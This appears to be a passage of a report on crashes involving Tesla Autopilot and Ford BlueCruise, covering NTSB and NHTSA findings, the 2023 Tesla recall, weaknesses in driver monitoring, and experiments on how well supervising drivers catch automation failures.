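The slow warnings made matters worse. On the Williston car, the first warning came after 1 to 5 minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds above 45 mph. In September 2016, Tesla shortened the delay to 2 minutes on an open road and 3 minutes behind another vehicle. At 74 mph, a car covers about two and a half miles in 2 minutes. Any detectable touch cancelled the warning and restarted the count, so at best the system could get drivers to touch the wheel every few minutes.

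More frequent checks would shorten the time a driver could spend on something other than driving, but without a camera the system would still check the driver's hands rather than their eyes.

Even a good driver-monitoring system needs a safe fallback when the driver doesn't respond. As a last step, Autopilot slowed to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. Christopher Hart, an NTSB member, wrote in a statement on the Williston report that a stopped car on a fast road may itself cause a collision. He asked whether carmakers should avoid the arrangement if it has no "graceful exit". Neither option is good, but stopping is probably still safer than letting the car drive on unsupervised, since it would stop only after the driver had ignored warnings.

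### What became of the recommendations

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had put those limits in place.

Tesla could have limited Autopilot to certain types of road in 2017. Its manual already described Autosteer as intended for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves only by ramps. The car used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road and adjust the maximum cruise speed. On the road where the Williston driver died, which had ordinary intersections, the car would have allowed a cruise speed of up to 90 mph. After the crash, Tesla made the timing of warnings depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot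 anywhere with adequate lane markings.

Strictly limiting Autopilot to roads with ramps would have made it unavailable in Williston and Delray Beach, where trucks crossed the highway. The drivers might still have been inattentive, but they would have had to steer themselves, which is hard to do for long without looking. The limit would not have helped Huang or the Culver City driver, who were on the kind of freeway Tesla intended the system for. The other recommendation, to sense driver engagement better, was more relevant to those two crashes.

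By August 2019, nearly two years after the NTSB made that recommendation, the other five carmakers had told the agency what they were doing in response, but Tesla had not replied.

NHTSA was also slow to act. Its first Autopilot investigation, prompted by the Williston crash, ended in January 2017, having found no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to work as designed. This was accurate, since Tesla had not designed them to detect a crossing truck, but it did not settle whether the design was safe for the people supervising it. The agency was still reluctant to regulate such systems in 2020, when the Board blamed it in the Delray Beach case, according to IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*.

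After the Mountain View investigation, the Board made further recommendations that year. It asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations and drivers' foreseeable misuse of it posed an unreasonable risk. It also asked NHTSA to help develop performance standards for driver monitoring systems, then require systems that met them, and to expand testing of collision avoidance systems in its consumer ratings. NHTSA (2020) replied to these requests in June.

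In August 2021, NHTSA opened a new defect investigation to examine misuse of Autopilot. It still had not issued the standards by 2026, when Homendy complained about their absence.

In 2017 the Board had also asked for carmakers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with automation on. NHTSA's 2021 reporting order led to reports of many of the crashes. But in May 2024 the agency still had to ask Tesla for its mileage with Autopilot on and off, and without those figures nobody outside the company could calculate a crash rate.

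### NHTSA's defect investigation

The 2021 investigation began with 11 incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. Fortune reported in 2022 that, where video existed, the drivers should have been able to see those vehicles an average of 8 seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash, too late for a driver who had not been watching to react.

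NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It set aside 489, many because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot turned out not to be on. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the remaining 467 fall into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.
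- In 145, the car lost grip and left the road, often in the wet.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car drifted out of its lane.

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for 10 seconds or more, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It was visible for 2 to 5 seconds in 42 crashes and for less than 2 seconds in 8.

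These times include the time needed to brake, so drivers had less time to react. At about 67 mph, a driver who can see a stationary hazard for 5 seconds has 3.1 seconds to start braking in time to stop, while one who can see it for 2 seconds has almost none. In at least half of the 109 crashes, then, an attentive driver had a realistic chance of stopping. In many of the rest, the driver probably had time only to make the crash less severe. NHTSA acknowledged this for the shortest cases, but its summary said that drivers had adequate time to "avoid or mitigate" all 211 frontal crashes, without separating those they could have avoided from those they could only have made less severe.

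Judging when a hazard became visible also involves some hindsight. A reviewer looking for a stopped truck in a video will spot it sooner than a driver who doesn't expect one. This matters less for the 19 hazards that were in view for over 10 seconds, and less given how late most drivers reacted. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with suitable data, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. If they had been watching but slow to react, more of them should have been braking by the last second before impact.

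These figures cannot show how often supervision fails overall, because NHTSA did not count the hazards that Autopilot drivers noticed in time. They also cannot show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous, because Tesla received automatic reports mostly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA based its case on the circumstances of the crashes instead of a crash rate.

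NHTSA also compared Autopilot with competing systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. When a driver steered a little by hand, the other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centering and then resumed it, but Autosteer resisted and then switched off, often leaving the cruise control on. Tesla drivers therefore had to apply some force to the wheel, but not enough to switch Autosteer off. The Culver City driver had noticed that Autopilot sometimes disengaged while he was holding the wheel. NHTSA examined 55 of the accidental switch-offs in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed within 5 seconds.

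NHTSA concluded that the mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations and the system's capabilities, leading to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. In 2017 the agency had asked whether the technology worked as designed, but by 2024 it was treating drivers' predictable lapses as a problem the design had to address, much as the NTSB had urged.

### The recall and NHTSA's doubts about it

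Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on December 12, 2023, covering every US model with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls whose "prominence and scope" might not be enough to keep drivers from misusing the feature. The report also states that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

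The remedy was a software update, which Tesla sent to the cars over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realize Autosteer was off | Optional setting that turns cruise control off too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
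| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they switched it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | One-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The third change is relevant to the Delray Beach crash, where the driver had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before impact. The suspension is probably the strongest change, because it can alter drivers' habits before an emergency and gives those who like using Autopilot a reason to watch the road. But the remedy still let people use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, which the NTSB had asked Tesla in 2017 to prevent.

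NHTSA closed its defect investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened a "recall query" the same day to examine whether the remedy worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, with some in each of the three earlier groups.

Twenty crashes do not show that the remedy failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, so 20 in roughly four months could be an improvement. But cars received the update at different times, and the count was preliminary. A fair comparison would need the mileage data that NHTSA was requesting from Tesla.

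NHTSA was also concerned that when its testers covered the camera inside the car, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The agency noted that Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation, and it wanted to know why.

Cars already on the road had a setting meant to prevent confusion about whether Autosteer was on, but it was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. The people most likely to misunderstand the system probably would not look for such a setting. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA questions why Tesla left some related fixes out of the recall, including an update to reduce crashes on wet roads.

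By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, had received the software remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate does not measure whether drivers watch the road more. As of late 2026, it was unclear whether NHTSA's query had reached a conclusion about this.

### Full Self-Driving and the product names

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets, but it is still a Level 2 system. During the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA recorded 75 crashes involving an earlier test version but did not include them in its three main groups.

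NHTSA has since investigated Full Self-Driving separately. In October 2024 it began examining about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. A Xinhua report carried by 新浪汽车, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), lists 58 reports as the initial evidence, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light and hit another vehicle.

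Even a driver who sees a red light may lose some of the time available to stop by waiting for the car to brake. A driver who brakes at every light before the car does will be safe but will get little benefit from the automation.

According to The Crash Report, a vehicle safety website, NHTSA had moved at least one Full Self-Driving inquiry to an engineering analysis by spring 2026. Its Autopilot investigation had also reached this more advanced stage. In July the agency closed an older investigation into Teslas that braked suddenly with nothing in front of them. It cited the low demonstrated hazard to drivers but said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect.

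A driver supervising an automated system must be able to override it, but an override can cause a crash that at first looks like a failure of the automation. On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a special crash investigation, a step it had taken nearly 50 times since 2016 for Teslas thought to be using driver assistance. Federal investigators later said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

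In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, after a hearing before an administrative judge, the department ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's license to sell cars in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department decided not to impose the suspension.

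NHTSA had criticized the name too, because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors used words such as "assist" and "team". Hart wrote in 2017 that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, but the public may not. Names probably affect what buyers believe, especially buyers who never open the manual. But the Culver City driver, who hadn't read his, understood that the car did not fully drive itself, and told investigators that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name for that reason. He still failed to see a fire truck with its emergency lights flashing.

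## Two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free system, 2024

After its Tesla investigations, the NTSB wanted carmakers to measure drivers' attention more directly than by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, uses a camera to track the driver's eyes. In early 2024, two drivers using it in hands-free mode hit stopped cars at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio, Texas, and the other eight days later in Philadelphia. The crashes killed three people. Neither driver braked or swerved, and neither car braked automatically.

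NHTSA had called Tesla an outlier for its weak checks on drivers, but Ford was not one. The NTSB noted in its 2026 report on the two crashes that Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had both rated BlueCruise favorably against its rivals. These crashes are therefore a better test than Tesla's of whether closer monitoring solves the problem. The test is still limited, because any crashes that the monitoring prevented left no record.

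### How the car monitors the driver's eyes

BlueCruise's hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. Its hands-free mode works only on mapped highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, at up to 80 mph. The NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers for this kind of restriction in 2017.

In both modes, a camera on the steering column estimates where the driver is looking. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windshield, the central screen, the instrument panel and the footwells, and treats the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windshield. After 5 continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the visual warning appears, the chime comes 3 seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the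 car gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

The weakness is that a driver can normally reset the count with a single forward glance of 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds, or 96 percent of the time, without getting a warning.

The camera system also detects only distraction, not drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it can't work while the car is steering itself.

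### San Antonio: a driver the system rated attentive

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving east on Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He hit the back of a Honda CR-V that had stopped in his lane and killed its driver, whose blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, though alcohol may have been the reason.

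The road was dry, straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Ford driver had a clear line of sight of 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds at his speed. Assuming full braking at 8 m/s², his time margin was:

$$T = \frac{396}{33.4} - \frac{33.4}{2 \times 8} \approx 11.9 - 2.1 = 9.8 \text{ seconds}$$

In practice he had less time, because at night it is harder to tell that a car ahead has stopped than to see the car. The main cue is that the car appears to grow as the driver approaches. But even a driver who realized the car had stopped when only 5 seconds away would have had 2.9 seconds to start braking. A woman driving ahead of the Ford noticed the Honda and changed lanes in time.

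The table combines the recorded data with the time the driver had left to start full braking.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | First warning to look at the road | Honda not yet in view |
| 11.9 | Honda comes into the line of sight | 9.8 s |
| 8 | Second warning | 5.9 s |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Driver looks at the screen | 2.9 to 1.5 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Looks at the road | 1.5 to 1.1 s |
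| 3.2 to 1.6 | Looks at the screen | 1.1 s to none |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Looks at the road | None |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Looks at the screen | None |
| 0.2 to 0 | Looks at the road | None |

The NTSB says in one passage that the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last 5 seconds, and in another that he looked for about 1 second. The individual glances it lists add up to 1.0 second, so 0.4 seconds is probably the length of his longest glance. Either way, he looked at the road far too little. Laboratory studies that the NTSB cites suggest that people often miss an unexpected hazard in glances this short.

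Throughout those 5 seconds, the system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. Each forward glance had reset the count. His longest recorded look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, within the 2-second maximum that NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance away from the road.

He had been looking away since before the Honda came into view, but the second warning came early enough, when he still had almost 6 seconds to start braking. He probably looked up about 2 seconds later, at the time of the last entry in Ford's log of gaze changes and warnings. The Honda was then about 200 metres ahead. By 5 seconds before impact, he was looking at the screen again. So the warning probably made him look back at the road, but not for long enough to notice that the Honda had stopped.

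A stricter reset rule might have helped more than an earlier warning. The NTSB estimated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. That estimate is slightly higher than the evidence supports, because most of the look that triggered the first warning happened before those 30 seconds, but the data show at least 10 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program, expects a warning after a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. Under that rule, he would have reached the limit at about the time of the second warning, but his quick glances at the road probably would not have reset the count.

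The driver had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and he understood that BlueCruise needed supervision. The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance and complacency, and found no evidence of fatigue. In one image from 2 seconds before impact, his left eye appears closed and his right eye is partly open. This might suggest drowsiness, but he was looking at the screen at that moment, which could also explain it.

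At the scene, the driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed this, since a driver who keeps glancing up can easily feel that he is watching the road, and the car gave him no sign that he wasn't in the last 5 seconds before the crash.

### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

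At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 at about 72 mph, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra as its driver was getting out and the Prius driver was standing beside it, killing both men.

The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Newsday reported that prosecutors charged her with DUI homicide.

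She had received a warning 26 seconds before the crash and looked back at the road within 3 seconds. For the last 5 seconds, the system classified her as looking at the road, this time with high confidence. But an image from 2 seconds before impact shows her left hand holding a dark rectangular object, apparently a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

To test whether the system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road, investigators put another driver in a parked 2022 Mach-E and matched the position in the image. The system correctly classified his gaze as off the road when he looked at the top of the bare steering wheel, but classified it as on the windshield when he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways. The camera was on the steering column, facing him, so it could not see the phone between the wheel and the windshield. The software could use only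 the direction of his gaze, which was much the same whether he looked at the phone or past it.

This shows that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without getting a warning, but it doesn't show that she did. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and neither the police nor the NTSB could examine what else was on the phone. Alcohol alone might explain why she did not react. A system that tracks only gaze would also fail to detect impairment from alcohol, since a drunk driver can look straight at a stopped car.

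### How long the stopped cars were visible in Philadelphia

It is less clear here than in San Antonio that an attentive driver could have stopped. The road curved, and the line of sight to the Elantra was at least 524 feet (160 metres), or about 5 seconds of travel at 71 mph. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford in the same lane may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them shortly before the crash.

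The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes, but the Ford's recorded data set a rough lower bound on how long before impact it did so. Two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors detected a moving vehicle, almost certainly the Genesis, 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right. That put it in the next lane, about 24 feet beyond the back of the Elantra. It was travelling at just under 50 mph, so given its length, it must have started to pass the Elantra about half a second earlier. The Elantra was therefore at least partly visible for about 2.5 seconds before impact, and possibly for as long as 5.

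The table gives the time margin for both cases, at the Ford's actual speed and at the speed limit, again with braking at 8 m/s².

| Distance at which the Elantra became visible | Margin at 71 mph | Margin at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 160 m (full line of sight) | 3.0 s | 6.7 s |
| 79 m (2.5 seconds away at 71 mph) | 0.5 s | 2.7 s |

At the speed limit, an attentive driver would have had a realistic chance of stopping in either case. At 71 mph, the chance of stopping depends on when the Genesis moved. In the worse case, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have hit the Elantra at about 50 mph, probably fast enough to kill people standing beside it or climbing out. Swerving would also have been risky, because a Toyota Corolla was passing in the next lane.

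The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and at least begin an evasive maneuver. This seems right if it means that a sober driver obeying the speed limit could have avoided the crash. The Genesis's swerve would have warned a driver who was watching the road, but the evidence does not establish that someone who first looked up at that moment, at the speed the car was actually going, had adequate opportunity to react.

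More data would probably have settled the matter. The module that recorded the traffic ahead kept only the last 2 seconds before impact, and in San Antonio it recorded nothing about the crash. No federal rule requires carmakers to record what their partial automation was doing. The police and the NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on.

Ford had a feature that could have slowed the car by adjusting its cruise speed to limits read from signs and maps, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. The NTSB inferred that the Philadelphia driver had not turned it on, because she was going more than 20 mph over the limit, the most the feature allows. Even with it on, she could have driven through the work zone at 65 mph. The hands-free mode also did not respond to the work zone, because the lanes were still wide enough for it to operate.

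### What the manual did not say about speeds above 65 mph

Both crashes happened above 65 mph, and Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above that speed. At lower speeds, the system may brake for a stationary vehicle if the sensors identify the vehicle as a hazard.

The NTSB pointed out that the owner's manual did not mention this limit. The manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system. Its description of automatic emergency braking was too reassuring. It gave the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting vehicles, including stationary ones, although it cautioned that darkness could reduce performance. Ford did not expect the braking system to work in conditions like these.

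A driver who had read the manual could therefore reasonably have expected two automatic functions to help if they missed a stopped car. Neither function was likely to help at over 70 mph in the dark, and Ford had not made clear that the driver was the only dependable safeguard.

Ford had good reason to worry about false alarms at high speed. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but a fixed object such as a bridge support can produce a signal like that of a stopped car. The faster the car is going, the farther away the software has to tell the two apart. At a firm deceleration of 4 m/s², the cruise control would have to start braking about 106 metres away to stop from 65 mph and 139 metres away to stop from 74.7 mph. Ford said the sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target at longer range. A car that brakes hard for an overpass may be hit from behind, and NHTSA had already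 investigated Teslas for braking with nothing in front of them.

Data from the Philadelphia crash show that the combined radar and camera system did not register the Elantra as a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, and then with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. Letting the cruise control respond at higher speeds would not have helped unless the sensors had also recognized the Elantra much sooner.

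None of this explains why the manual left out the limit. Knowing about it probably would not have saved anyone in these two crashes, since a driver who isn't looking can't use the information. But it could help a driver who sees a stopped car, because they would have no reason to wait for the automation to brake. Some drivers might also choose to stay below that speed.

Ford could also have limited the hands-free mode to 65 mph, so that drivers could take their hands off the wheel only at speeds where the cruise control might respond to a stopped car. But drivers on a 70 mph highway would then have to go slower than much of the traffic or give up the hands-free mode, and some would give it up.

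Better emergency braking would help whether or not the driver was watching. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require them to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent the collision. The NTSB calculated that a car going 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the same distance as a car that meets the 62 mph requirement. According to a study the NTSB cites, hitting the obstacle at 39 mph instead of 74 mph would cut the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. The braking would start only about 1.3 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the obstacle, and a driver who had just looked up would probably use most of that time reacting.

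### The probable causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, likely by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It also found that the crash was partly due to the Honda's position in the lane and to the fact that the car's systems, including emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the Honda.

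The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because she was distracted, likely by her phone, and impaired by alcohol, with cannabis possibly worsening the impairment. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of the automation. Her speed contributed to the crash, as did Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise.

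Neither probable-cause statement mentions the camera monitoring, even though the NTSB concluded elsewhere in the report that it was ineffective against the kind of distraction seen in San Antonio and would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without a warning. In the Mountain View crash, the NTSB had listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. It did not explain the difference, but it may have been reluctant to fault a system it considered better than monitoring by steering-wheel torque alone. Someone who read only the probable causes would learn that both drivers were distracted, but not that their cars had rated them as attentive.

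It is hard to tell how much BlueCruise contributed to the Philadelphia crash. A drunk driver speeding at 3 a.m. could easily have crashed without it, but she would have had to steer, which would have made it harder to hold a phone in front of her face. The San Antonio crash gives clearer evidence of how people supervise automation, because the driver appeared sober, knew the system and had plenty of time to react.

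### The recommendations and what followed

The NTSB (2026) announced its findings on March 31, when Homendy said, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology." The agency made six new recommendations.

| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended |
|---|---|
| Ford | Warn drivers about repeated short looks away, distinguish a phone in the line of sight from the road, and time warnings to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible |
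| Ford | Keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and set tighter limits on speeding |
| NHTSA | Require similar driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 automation |
| NHTSA | Require those cars to record data on the automation, including warnings and faults |
| NHTSA | Require those cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes it must report |
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines on combining safety features, keeping drivers engaged, reducing complacency and misuse, and setting maximum speeds that match what the systems can do |

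The recommendations on driver monitoring address the failures in both crashes. Counting repeated glances would mostly require software changes. Recognizing a phone that the camera can't see is harder and might require adding another camera or moving the existing one. Because eye tracking can't detect when a driver's mind is wandering, the NTSB also favored designs that keep drivers involved, such as letting them make small steering corrections without switching the system off. Ford's system already allowed this, but neither driver was doing it before the crash.

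Both recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles. The NTSB did not ask the company to change the monitoring in cars already on the road.

It also repeated a 2022 request that NHTSA require all new cars to have technology that detects drunk drivers and prevents or limits their driving. Congress had set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on impaired driving technology, but NHTSA missed it and did not plan to finish analyzing public comments until November 2026. Such technology would have addressed the clearest danger in the Philadelphia crash, a driver too impaired to supervise the system.

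Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would give the recommendations "serious consideration", as KVIA reported. Ford's statement about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the monitoring worked as Ford had designed it. NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation had cleared Tesla on similar grounds in 2017. In letters dated April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to report within 90 days what they had done or planned to do.

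NHTSA was already investigating BlueCruise for a possible defect. When it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025, it had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving the Mach-E and comparable Fords. In June, NHTSA (2025) asked Ford for more information and said it knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, including the two fatal crashes.

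A crash rate for BlueCruise is hard to calculate from the available counts. Drivers had covered one billion hands-free miles with the system by the fall of 2026, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Through the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 crashes with Level 2 automation in use, three of them fatal, while Tesla had reported 2,439. But Ford probably missed some crashes. The data its cars sent back did not show whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called.

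In December 2026, Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise that will drive from highway on-ramp to off-ramp, including interchanges and merges, under the driver's supervision. Levin reported in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford sees the system as groundwork for driving from one address to another. If the new version needs help less often than the current one, drivers will probably watch the road less, and the car will need better driver monitoring to keep them as attentive as they are now.

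## Experiments on whether supervising people catch a machine's errors

Crash reports leave out most drivers who noticed the hazard in time, so they can't show how often supervision works. Experimenters can measure this by exposing many people to the same machine failure and counting how many catch it.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Most of the researchers worked for Volvo Cars. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes and then met an obstacle that the system did not respond to. Twenty-one of them (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

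Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analyzed video of the same 76 drives. The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg, with a safety driver in the back seat acting as the automation. They followed another car at up to 70 km/h until it swerved out of the lane, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The XC90 did not brake or give a warning.

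A driver who first saw the object at that point had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking, assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s². The driver had longer to start steering, and all 55 drivers who avoided the object steered around it. The object had also been visible earlier for about 3 seconds as they came over a crest, before the car in front hid it again.

The drivers knew that they might have to act. The researchers had told them to supervise continuously and had given examples of things the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 had classroom training. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got reminders, which did keep people's eyes on the road. In the last 2 seconds, all but one were looking ahead the whole time.

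Yet a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered. Afterward, 95 percent of them said they had expected the automation to act. The typical driver showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, whether or not they trusted the car to handle it. But low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before the object, and high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. This delay arises when a supervising driver waits to see whether the car will respond.

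Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the other 30. The researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who had just hit an obstacle may have explained it by saying that they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the rule might help more when a car suddenly steers the wrong way. But the result fits NHTSA's finding that many Autopilot drivers crashed with their hands on the wheel, as Tesla wanted.

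The track had no other traffic, and some drivers may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the garbage bag (8 of 30 and 13 of 46), so the bag seeming safe to drive over can't explain much. With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate for this situation could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent. That rate is for one difficult failure after half an hour, and it doesn't measure how often supervising drivers crash per mile.

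These comparisons are all between people supervising automation. A more recent driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared supervising drivers with manual drivers. In the three events where a hazard developed, the supervising drivers made their first relevant maneuver later and closer to a collision, though there was little sign that they were slower to look at the hazard. Manual drivers tended to act in anticipation, and drivers who expect the car to respond have less reason to do so.

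### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have timed takeovers far more often when the car asks for one than when it does not. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request or critical event and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean was 2.72 seconds across 520 average times, each from one group or experimental condition.

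Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. Much of this range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. People use the time they have, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean the driver couldn't have been faster. The mean in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds.

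The 1.45 seconds describes variation among averages. Individual drivers also vary, and more so in conditions where the average is longer. A safe time margin has to cover slow drivers too. Suppose drivers take 2.14 seconds on average, as in the Level 2 conditions Zhang and colleagues collected, with a standard deviation 40 percent as large as the mean. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in seven needs more than 3 seconds, and more than half need longer than the 1.9 seconds that the test-track drivers had for braking.

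Holding a phone or other device delayed drivers' responses by 1.33 seconds on average in studies that directly compared it with not holding one. That delay alone would use up much of the time available to react in many of the crashes described earlier.

Nearly all of these studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and only five used a real car. Most also tested Level 3 or higher automation and gave the driver a request to take over. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times came from conditions without a request, although a Level 2 driver often has to act without one. Drivers who never take over, like half of those who crashed on the Volvo track, have no takeover time and so are left out of the averages.

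Looking away from the road, even briefly, can slow a driver's reactions after the driver looks back. The NTSB describes a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007) in which people drove manually while glancing at a display inside the car. Occasionally, after the driver had looked back at the road, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision. Drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions after glances of less than 1.1 seconds, but took 2 seconds and collided more often after glances of more than 1.6 seconds.

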